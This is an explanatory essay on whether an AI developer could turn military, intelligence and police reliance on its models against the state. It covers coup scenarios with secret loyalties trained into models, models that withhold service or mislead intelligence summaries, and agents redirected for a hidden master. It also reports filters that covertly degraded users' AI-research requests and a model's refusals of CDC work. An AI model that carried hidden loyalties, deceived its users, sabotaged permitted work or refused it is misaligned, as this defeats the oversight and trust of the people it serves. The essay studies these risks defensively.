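# Military and police reliance on commercial AI models, and whether a developer could use it against the state

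## The state's monopoly on force and how reliance on AI could weaken it

Armies, intelligence services and police forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) built by a few private companies. The general-purpose models that people use to draft letters and write software also have military and intelligence applications. In the *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published in February 2026, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic described its model Claude as "extensively deployed" across the US Department of Defense and other security agencies. His examples included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

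A state compels obedience through its armed forces, intelligence services and police. When they come to depend on an AI model, its developer may gain leverage over them. Whether the developer could use that leverage to weaken, mislead or redirect them is partly a technical question and partly an old political question about who owns the weapons. Nobody has documented a case in which the developer of a leading model secretly turned it against its own government. The concern is based on known features of the technology, laboratory experiments and scenarios, which deserve very different degrees of confidence.

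### Models, weights and agents

A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer. The developer is the company that trains the model, together with any leaders or insiders who can alter it. Instead of writing the model's rules by hand, the developer trains it by running a program that feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to bring the next outputs slightly closer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model, while everyone else has to send their questions to someone who does. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

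Later stages of training, called fine-tuning, shape a model's manner and priorities, including what it refuses to do and whose instructions it puts first. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, said in an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*) that the people who run fine-tuning are the best placed to give a model secret goals. A buyer cannot read such goals directly from the model's weights.

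An agent is a model that can use tools to open files, run programs and send messages, then look at the results and carry on. It can act directly, while a model that only answers questions has to work through a person, who may doubt the answer. The economics writer Noah Smith wrote in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion, March 2026) that agents had become reliable within the previous few months and could carry out longer and more sophisticated tasks.

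### Weber, and the sceptic's use of Weber

Discussions of the state's monopoly on force usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. His *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) argues that a state differs from other associations because it successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. People other than soldiers and police officers can also use force, as when a private guard restrains a thief, but only with the state's permission and within the limits it sets.

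In the same lecture, Weber held that organised rule requires an obedient staff and control of the material goods needed for violence. The staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate and partly because they stand to lose their pay and honour. Weber argued that the modern state emerged when monarchs took the means of administration, war and finance from people who had held them in their own right. As a result, modern soldiers do not own their artillery, just as factory workers do not own their looms. Weber compared this process to the way capitalist enterprise took tools away from independent producers.

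One sceptical argument holds that the head of an AI company could not seize power even with the best software in the world, because the state could send the police, and if necessary the army, to the buildings where the software runs. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made the argument bluntly in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026), written during a dispute over the limits that Anthropic placed on military use of Claude. He reasoned that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, the US government will either subordinate the company that controls it or destroy that company, because "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it". Smith's Noahpinion essay reaches the same conclusion, arguing that no state lets a private firm keep a nuclear bomb. A short 2026 forum post, *AI researchers don't understand the state*, adds the complaint that people who forecast the future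 of AI treat governments as passive and never ask why a government would let a company win.

The historical evidence mostly supports scepticism that a developer could use its AI against the state. Arms manufacturers have long had weapons on their premises, but Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers, whom the military trains and who are strongly committed to the law. There are also many manufacturers, and they would all have to collude. In the corporate coups that did happen, rich American firms got local soldiers to do the fighting in very poor countries. Davidson thinks AI could remove both obstacles if weapons no longer needed soldiers and only one, two or three companies had the most powerful systems, neither of which is true today.

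Still, the sceptical argument conflates two claims, that a state would want to stop such a company and that it would be able to. Thompson and Smith argue mainly for the first. Smith even grants that a company in sole control of superhuman AI would reduce governments to subordinates, which is why he expects them to seize control early. His argument gives no assurance that a state could still stop the company if it acted late.

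### What the sceptic takes for granted

A state can count on soldiers to seize an AI company's data centre only if they can operate without the company, and they may depend on its model. The officials who plan the raid may learn what the company is doing from summaries the model wrote. They may also use the model to plan the operation and to defend the network that carries their orders.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, described the extreme case in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?* In this scenario, the police and military come to depend wholly on one company, whose AI follows the chief executive instead of the chain of command, as though foreign double agents staffed the entire government. The scenario requires AI progress to become so fast that a lead of a few months turns into an enormous lead in ability. A more modest version doesn't require this. In a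 forum discussion, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (AGI means human-level AI and ASI means superhuman AI), one participant pointed out that a government would have to prepare a takeover of the technology companies in secret, and asked how it could do so when those companies own its means of communication. A government could use its own secure networks, but secrecy would be harder if it had moved its planning onto a supplier's systems.

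Information matters as much as firepower in this contest. Davidson's account of coups in the AXRP interview relies on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly side with whoever they expect to win. This is why coup plotters have traditionally captured the radio station. Armed men need to know whom to obey and what other armed men are about to do, so anyone who can distort that knowledge has some influence over how they use force.

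An AI model fits both of Weber's categories, equipment and staff. A state that rents one returns part of the means of administration to private hands. The model also does staff work, including analysts' reading, clerks' drafting and some planning. Pay, honour and a belief in the ruler's legitimacy kept the officials Weber described obedient, but a model has no salary to lose, and its obedience comes from training by the developer.

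### The case for a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought in April 2025, gives the fullest account of the danger and identifies three risk factors. The first is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey a single leader and could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every ruler has so far needed. The second is *secret loyalty*, where someone deliberately gives a system a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. The third is *exclusive access*, where only a handful of people can use AI with unmatched abilities in strategy, weapons design or hacking. These factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to instil loyalties that outside inspectors are not equipped to find.

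Singular loyalty mainly suits a head of state, who can publicly demand obedient machines and justify this as following the chain of command. Exclusive access and secret loyalty suit a developer better. A developer has exclusive access to its newest models by default. Secret loyalty is harder, as Davidson acknowledged in the AXRP interview. Training data records or curious employees could expose it, as could a test invented five years later and run on a stored copy of the weights.

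Davidson and colleagues were writing about AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and they said all three risk factors depend on systems "much more advanced" than those available at the time. Singular and secret loyalty also depend on governments and armies using such systems. They said it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model that existed in April 2025 without anyone noticing, though that judgement becomes less reliable as newer models replace those. Even so, it would be a mistake to cite their coup scenarios, in which automated forces take a capital for a hidden master, as a forecast of what a language model in an intelligence office can do.

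### Lesser harms, and what they require

A developer could do a lot of damage well short of a coup. *Withholding* means cutting off or restricting a model that the state's forces rely on. For example, on the night of a riot, a police force could lose the system that sorts its emergency calls. *Deceiving* means making the model mislead its users, such as by leaving every report that concerns the developer out of an intelligence summary. *Redirecting* means making the model act for someone else, as when an agent that schedules drone patrols keeps them away from a site the developer wants unwatched. Withholding is possible even with ordinary software, while redirecting requires a model that can take actions itself or people who follow its instructions without checking them.

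For any of this to work against a state, four things have to be true at once:

1. The model does something that matters to the use of force.
2. The developer has kept some influence over the model, or planted some before delivery.
3. Nobody notices the effect and corrects it in time.
4. The state has no adequate substitute at hand.

An AI model can matter to a military without controlling weapons. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, argues in Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology* (2026) that the Pentagon has so much bureaucracy because it has to make a myriad of separate decisions fit together, and that systems that summarise and combine information are valuable to it for that reason. If he is right, administrative uses deserve as much attention as those involving weapons, although a model that only polishes press releases gives its developer very little leverage.

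A developer can influence a model while the state is using it if the model runs on the developer's computers or the developer supplies its updates. The developer can also train a behaviour into the weights before the state receives them, and cutting the connection afterwards does not remove that behaviour.

How much time a state has to notice depends on the harm. Withholding is obvious within minutes, and the only issue is how fast the state can recover. With deception, the main difficulty is noticing it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, saw the notorious slowness of military purchasing as a reason to worry more, although it might seem to leave plenty of time for checks. Hadshar argued that an institution that adopts new technology slowly may never form the habit of vetting it, and may then rush under the pressure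 of a rivalry. The Manhattan Project, Hadshar noted, took only four or five years. Hadshar also warned that if one supplier is far ahead, the only systems able to check its systems may be its own, a problem that more time would not solve.

In early 2026, the availability of substitutes was the condition the United States appeared to meet best. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Department of Defense had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced an agreement for classified work on the same day the department broke with Anthropic, according to a news report quoted in Stratechery. Neither fact establishes whether the replacements are adequate. Even with a new agreement, the department would still have to rebuild the software designed around the old model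 and retrain the people who used it, and an open-weight model may be good enough for summaries but fail at harder tasks.

Because all four conditions must hold, a remedy needs to prevent only one. The chance that the route works is the product of the chances of the four conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of those chances were one in two, the route would have a one in sixteen chance of working, and a remedy that cut any one of them to one in ten would lower that to one in eighty. A state that cannot inspect a model well can keep it away from critical work. If it needs the model there, it can hold a fixed copy on its own computers or, as Davidson and colleagues advise for military systems, buy from several providers.

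A remedy that prevents one harm may not prevent another. Testing a model for hidden behaviour does not stop a developer from openly ending the service. A fixed copy of the model still works after the service ends, but it keeps any hidden behaviour it learned in training. A spare model works well if the developer withholds the main one, but it does not help against deception that nobody has noticed unless analysts run both models and compare the results.

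The conditions are also not independent. A supplier with a long lead tends to get the most important work, is the hardest to vet, and leaves the buyer with the poorest alternatives, so a long lead makes three of the four conditions more likely at once. Much therefore depends on how close the competition is. Cotra, in the Planned Obsolescence post, put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another and called ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. A ministry that has built its systems around one company's model may still find it expensive to switch.

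## Where armies, intelligence services and police use frontier models

A developer gains leverage over the state's forces only where its model does work that matters to them. The United States has the fullest public record of such work, although much of it comes from officials praising their own programmes or from unnamed sources. Most of the record concerns two platforms, GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System. GenAI.mil gives Department of Defense staff access to commercial chatbots, mainly for office work. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform for battlefield intelligence and planning. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds a developer's model into a system the state uses.

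### How the models reached the US military

At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models that military laboratories had built for themselves. James Mazol, a senior research official there, gave that estimate in September 2026, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026). Commercial frontier models were already in classified use by the start of 2025. Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024, and Amodei described the company as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

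In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) presented them as a way to speed up the adoption of advanced AI. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify the missions. Because the $200 million is a ceiling, it gives little idea of how much the department uses the models. Counting more broadly, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the defence work of nine AI firms, well under one per cent of a military budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

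The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) disclosed more about these deals, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including warfighting, intelligence and logistics, and those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on classified networks.

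Under all four contracts, the developers may also receive briefings on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. In return, they advise the department on its AI strategy, take part in its tabletop exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. The department therefore relies on the developers for advice as well as software, including advice on the software's risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the outlet that this was a conflict of interest. Much is missing from the released papers, because the government redacted the later additions to the contracts and, of the agreements for classified networks, had released only OpenAI's.

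For a time, Anthropic's Claude was more or less the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His description fits the classified systems, which matter most for the use of force, but not the whole department, which had Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil from December 2025 and dozens of open-weight models.

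The department has since widened its choice. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks (Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Four develop models: Google, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The others are the chipmaker NVIDIA and three large cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, so the agreements do not give the department eight interchangeable models. The announcement left unclear what the models would do, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted, and a July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) criticised the department for not telling Congress or the public how it uses the tools.

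### Office work

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with Gemini as its only model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, repeats earlier reporting that the launch was so abrupt that people in one Army office wondered whether hackers were behind the pop-up inviting them to try it. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and typical uses include filling in travel forms and other document-heavy work in planning, policy and logistics.

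Officials counted 1.2 million users of the portal in April 2026 and 1.7 million by September, out of a workforce of about 3 million. Mazol thought that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure than the all-time total Mazol gave that same week, so at least one of the two counts must be wrong or measure something else.

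Clerks, contracting officers and staff officers act on this output. An error in a memo usually has to get past several readers and may take days or weeks to affect an operation, if it ever does. Logistics is the exception, because a wrong parts order can ground aircraft weeks later without anyone having made a military decision.

### Intelligence analysis, planning and targeting

Amodei's list of government uses for Claude began with intelligence analysis. A language model can read far more reports and intercepted messages than an analyst can, translate them and condense them into a draft. Analysts act on the draft, and commanders or ministers act on what the analysts pass up. An error in a routine assessment might take days to have any effect, and another source may contradict it before then, but when the same material is used to draw up a list of targets, the delay can shrink to minutes.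 Intelligence services publish very little about which models their analysts use or how often, so their dependence on any one developer is unknown.

Far more is public about Maven. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data into one picture for commanders. It grew out of Project Maven, an effort of the past decade to bring AI into American warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported that its contract ceiling is nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 and that the whole Marine Corps became eligible for accounts on October 1, 2026. In Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), Mazol said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

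A language model is only one part of Maven, which also uses image recognition to pick out objects in drone footage and Palantir's software to combine the data. Both would presumably keep working if a developer withdrew its language model, though commanders would lose whatever speed the model had added.

The most consequential use on record is in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. The most detailed public account is *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. While planners prepared the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. After strikes, the AI tools assessed the damage. Claude powered part of the American version of Maven. *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), Post reporting reprinted by The News International,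 adds that most parts of the military used Claude and Maven together every day.

It is less certain how much of this Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. None of these accounts separates the language model's role from that of the rest of Maven.

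People still approve the targets. Legal advisers review each proposed target, and a three-star commander usually signs off. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision, while AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, and 13,000 in the first 38 days. At that pace, a commander may have little time to consider each target and probably has to rely on lists that staff prepared and checked earlier.

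On the first day a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media. The building was on an American target list. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry reportedly found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. The school had once belonged to a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015. Nobody has established that Maven or Claude played any part, and a former senior defence official cautioned against assuming it, because the United States had kept target lists for Iran for decades. Even so, the case suggests that outdated information can sit in a database for ten years without causing harm and then lead to deaths within hours of an order to attack. A model that draws on the database will repeat the error unless someone checks the information against newer evidence.

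The evidence that Claude was used in the January 3, 2026 raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro is weaker. Reuters' *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) repeated the Wall Street Journal's report that the operation used Claude through Palantir, but Reuters could not verify it. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* noted that nobody had explained what the model did.

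Both episodes suggest that a developer may know little about how the military uses its model. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Anthropic's technology had been used in the raid. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had been used in the Minab strike, he said he did not know. A developer that cannot see an operation would find it hard to interfere with it specifically, though it could still cut off the model for everyone or plant a behaviour in it in advance.

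### Cyber operations, software and drones

Amodei also named cyber operations among Claude's uses, and the 2025 contracts mention cybersecurity. A model can look for flaws in software, write code that exploits or repairs them, and read network logs for signs of an intruder. An error takes minutes or hours to have an effect if an operator reviews each step, but has an immediate effect if an agent runs the commands itself. The published material does not show which arrangement American cyber units use.

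Writing software is a slower route. A programmer or office worker asks a model for code, tests it and installs it, and a fault may then go unnoticed for months until some condition triggers it. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, which announced a tool for building custom assistants on GenAI.mil, gives the example of financial officers building their own apps to analyse data. Such apps are very different from the software inside a missile or a radio. It is not publicly known how much code from frontier models has reached weapons or command networks.

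Errors can cause harm fastest in drones, because a machine that steers itself can crash or attack within seconds of a mistake. The evidence of reliance on frontier models is also weakest for drones. The contracts list autonomous systems as an area of work, but OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The self-guiding drones in recent news reports run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Such software is usually small and built for one job, since a frontier model needs far more computing power than a small aircraft can carry.

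### Police and immigration enforcement

The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, most of which buy their own software. They usually get AI as part of a specialist supplier's product, and a police chief may not know which company's model it uses.

Report writing has the clearest link to a frontier developer. In April 2024 Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, launched Draft One, which uses an OpenAI model to turn body camera audio into a draft report. The officer corrects and signs the draft, and prosecutors and judges then rely on it. An error could affect a charging decision within a day or two, or surface months later at a trial. If OpenAI withdrew the model, officers would have to go back to writing reports themselves, which would be inconvenient but pose little threat to public order.

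Software for searching evidence does more of the analysis. In 2024 the Avon and Somerset force in England tested Söze, an Australian program that looks for leads in case files. It reportedly processed the material from 27 complex cases in about 30 hours. Detectives decide what to follow up, so an error would most likely leave a lead unpursued. It is unclear whether the program needs a frontier model.

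In immigration enforcement, commercial models inform decisions that are closer to the use of physical force. In January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an inventory of its AI systems, which includes a Palantir tool that uses commercial language models to sort, translate and summarise tips from the public. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used it since May 2025. Investigators use the results to choose which tips to act on, so a bad translation could send armed officers to the wrong address the same day, and a bad ranking could leave an urgent tip unread.

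ICE also agreed in April 2025 to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform that helps it select and track people for deportation. Reuters describes Palantir's platforms as widely used in federal law enforcement. But a Palantir contract is poor evidence of reliance on a frontier model, because these platforms mainly connect databases and did so for years before language models were useful. Most police work either depends little on any particular frontier developer or depends on one to an unknown extent.

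### Allies and rivals

Israel's military also used Maven in the Iran campaign, according to five people who spoke to the Washington Post, and it carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in less than two weeks. The Post connects Claude only with the American version of Maven, so it is unclear which model, if any, the Israelis had. In a better-known earlier case, American technology companies quietly helped Israel track targets during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon (Altoona Mirror, 2026).

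NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. Most members therefore rely on a company in another country. They have to consider both what the US government might order the supplier to do and what the supplier might do on its own, and their police have no jurisdiction at its headquarters.

The defence outlet C4ISRNET said in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had reportedly used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own defence systems. Once those systems are trained, the American developers have no service to withdraw, although some of their models' behaviours may carry over into them.

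### How deep the reliance goes

Some signs suggest that this reliance would be hard to undo, because new systems are replacing older ones that staff could have fallen back on. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. In June 2026 CDAO retired GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and began moving its functions to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini.

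The loss of people may matter more. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, on a team that had to write a report for Congress after losing members. Glassman told the team to use GenAI.mil, and the team later told him the report was the best in five years. A department that fills vacancies with software cannot easily return to the old method, because the people who knew it have left. It may also be unable to judge the software well. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, doubts that the Pentagon has the data to monitor many of its proprietary systems.

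Most of the daily use still looks shallow. CDAO (2026) reported in June that 1.6 million people had sent tens of millions of prompts in the portal's first six months, or roughly a dozen to sixty prompts each. Mazol's estimate of half a million near-daily users is hard to reconcile with that total, because even at one prompt per working day they alone would have sent about 60 million. Use may have grown over the summer, or the estimate may be too high. Early users praised the portal for memos, slides and award packages, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, but some doubted that it would ever do much more. Glassman did not expect everyone to adopt it, because so many of the department's people are mechanics. Computing power also limits use. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said in September that the department did not have the capacity to put AI into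 everything.

The same caution applies to the figures for agents. Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 of them in two weeks, and CDAO counted hundreds of thousands by June. Yet in September an unnamed official told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way for other software to call the models and could not work inside an email inbox. Both accounts can be true if most of the agents counted are chatbots with saved instructions and a few files, which can draft an after-action report but cannot send it. The official paid for Claude privately and claimed to get as much done with it in 20 minutes at home as in four hours on government systems.

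## What control a developer keeps after delivering a model

A developer can exploit an army's reliance on its model only through a control point, meaning any place where it can still affect the model's behavior or availability. The main control points are training, the weights, standing instructions, safety filters, hosting, updates and the developer's on-site staff. Depending on the contract, a developer may keep all of them after delivery or almost none.

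### From training to staff on site

Training gives a developer the most influence, since it shapes almost everything about a model's behaviour, but it is slow. A large training run takes months, though fine-tuning may take only days. The traces it leaves are the training data, the records of each run and the saved intermediate copies of the model, all of which the developer keeps unless a contract obliges it to hand them over. The customer receives a file of numbers. In NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers describe AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department of Defense cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. The lawyers were defending the government's decision to exclude Anthropic, so the description suited their case, but it is fair because a model, unlike a circuit board,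 has no design drawings for an inspector to check it against.

After training ends, the developer's control over a model depends largely on who holds a copy of the weights. If only the developer has one, it can replace the file overnight, and the customer will notice at most a change in the answers. A customer with its own copy is much safer, because the developer cannot recall or edit that copy. The customer can also check for tampering by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes. A matching hash proves that the file is the one the developer delivered, but the customer cannot use it to find out what the developer trained into the model.

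A customer with its own copy of a model may not be free to improve it. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a Business Law Today article on the department's rights in AI systems, argues that the department needs systems it can modify and upgrade. A ministry that may run a model but not retrain it has to go back to the developer whenever it wants a better one.

Standing instructions are text that a model receives before each user's request, setting out its role, the sources it should use and what it should avoid. Anyone who can edit them can change the model's behaviour for every user within minutes, without retraining it. One added sentence could make a tool that sorts incoming reports rank a whole category last. Standing instructions are the easiest control point to audit because they are in plain language, but the customer has to be able to see them. A developer that runs the service can hide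 some of them from the customer, and an integrator that builds the system, such as Palantir, can write its own.

Safety filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that check requests and answers. They can block a request or pass it to a weaker model, and a developer can adjust them far faster than it can retrain the model. An example from June 2026 involved Anthropic's commercial customers, not a government. The filters on its new model, Claude Fable 5, sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, which Anthropic expected to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Toohey (2026), in *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*. Users could see when this happened. But if someone asked for help developing new AI models, the system covertly altered the request to hamper the work, according to Wright (2026), in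 *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*.

Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the technical document published with the model. After protests it apologised and made the refusals visible. Some users complained in November that covert interference was happening again, but nobody has confirmed this. The June episode shows that a developer running its own filters can degrade work on a chosen subject without the user seeing any sign of it. If a developer did not disclose the practice, a customer would have to infer it from disappointing results.

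Filters and refusals can also hinder a government's work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem together with its partners and the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no sign that the CDC suspected malice. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much weaker filter, which gives each request a risk score but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

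Hosting a model means running the computers it works on. The host can cut off the service within seconds, slow it down or substitute a weaker model. It can also read what users type, unless the system prevents this. Users may not notice a substitution, and the host holds the records that would prove it. If a cloud company hosts the model instead of the developer, the power to switch it off passes to that company, so a state that has shut the developer out may still depend on a private firm.

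Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude with a patch that changes a few lines, as a supplier of ordinary software can, and has to train a new model that replaces the old one completely. A customer that receives the new model as a file therefore knows exactly when the change happens and can test the model before switching. It has to test everything again, because there is no short list of changed lines to inspect. If the customer uses a service that the developer runs, a new version can arrive without the customer doing anything, and the customer may learn of it only from an announcement.

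Developers may also place staff inside the customer's organisation. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), first published on February 28, OpenAI promised to send engineers with security clearances to help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers involved. With the right permissions, an engineer can change a setting or disconnect a database in an afternoon. System logs should record the change, but someone has to read them to notice it. Advice is harder to trace. If an engineer persuades a planning team to leave one source out of its search tool, the only record may be an email. Staff on site also learn what the military does with the model.

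### Four ways of hosting a model

The control points a developer keeps after delivery depend mainly on where the model runs and who runs it. The table compares four arrangements and omits training because it always happens before delivery.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do during use | What the state can examine | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service run by the developer | Change the instructions, the filters or the model itself; end the service | The answers, and whatever the developer discloses | The CDC's use of commercial Claude in 2025 comes close, though partner companies were involved |
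| Developer's service in a government cloud | Run and update the filters; help operate the system through its staff; end the service if the contract allows | The answers, and any logs the contract opens to it | OpenAI's February 2026 agreement |
| Static deployment run by a third party on a classified network | Nothing directly, though the third party can change the instructions or stop the service | The behaviour of a fixed version, before and during use | Claude on Department of Defense networks |
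| Weights held and run by the state | Nothing, unless the state lets its staff in | The behaviour of a fixed version, and its internal activity | No known public contract for a closed frontier model; open-weight models are the nearest equivalent |

OpenAI's agreement belongs in the second row because the model runs only in the cloud, in classified environments, and OpenAI keeps control of the filters and other safeguards around it. OpenAI's statement does not specify who owns the computers. OpenAI ruled out putting its models on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field, such as drones, which could run a model without a connection to the cloud. It also said it could check for itself whether the department was respecting the agreed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by running and updating classifiers. It did not say whether its staff would read the department's requests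 or see only the filters' results.

OpenAI presented all this as a strength, arguing that its limits had technical backing while other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. This is a reasonable argument if the concern is that a government will misuse the model. But the same features are a drawback if the developer might misuse its position, because a company that can update a filter to block unlawful surveillance can also update it to block something lawful.

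The department signed this agreement while it was moving to exclude Anthropic, whose model ran in an arrangement that gave the developer much less control. The department cared about the legal difference between the two contracts. OpenAI accepted a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", although its contract also spelled out limits drawn from existing law and policy. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions of its own, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Lin, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department therefore chose the supplier with more control over its model during use, which suggests that its officials were thinking more about contract terms than about technical control.

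### What the court found about Claude on military networks

The best public evidence about a static deployment comes from the lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the department declared it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Lin ruled on August 27, 2026 by summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. She found the following undisputed or unrebutted:

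- Anthropic's role in deployment ends with providing the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
- The deployed model is static and cannot change or degrade on its own.
- Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the department's staff type.
- Each new version replaces the old one whole, and cloud providers and the department test it before approving it for use.

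In those tests, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests and only responds to the department's feedback. Lin did not name the cloud providers in her account of the tests. Some may have a financial interest in Anthropic, since Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) disclosed that Google and Amazon Web Services, two of the largest providers, each owned at least 10% of the company's stock.

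These findings rest largely on a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in the outcome. No court sent an engineer to inspect the network. The evidence is still stronger than the company's word alone, because the department controls access to its own networks and had a strong reason to produce proof of a hidden connection, yet its official record contained nothing about how one might work. Its lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing when it helped their argument. The findings cover the department's national security systems, not the commercial version of Claude or other developers' models.

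A model whose weights never change can still give worse answers over time, because the databases it searches can go out of date and an integrator can rewrite its instructions. Michael, the under secretary, had warned the department that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin's findings rule that out for a deployed copy, because Anthropic has no way to introduce new data to it.

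### The kill switch and the black box

The government's original case was that Anthropic might use a "kill switch", which Anthropic denied having. In a declaration of March 17, 2026, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, dated March 24, left this claim out and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers had told the court that access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern", and they argued instead that Anthropic might supply a poisoned update. The fact that the government backed away from its claim is better evidence against a kill switch than Anthropic's denials are.

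Lin's ruling did not settle the matter, because Anthropic was also fighting a second designation, under a different law, in a federal appeals court in Washington. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the appeals court had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The firm expected the technical case for the designation to fail if the appeals judges read the evidence as Lin had.

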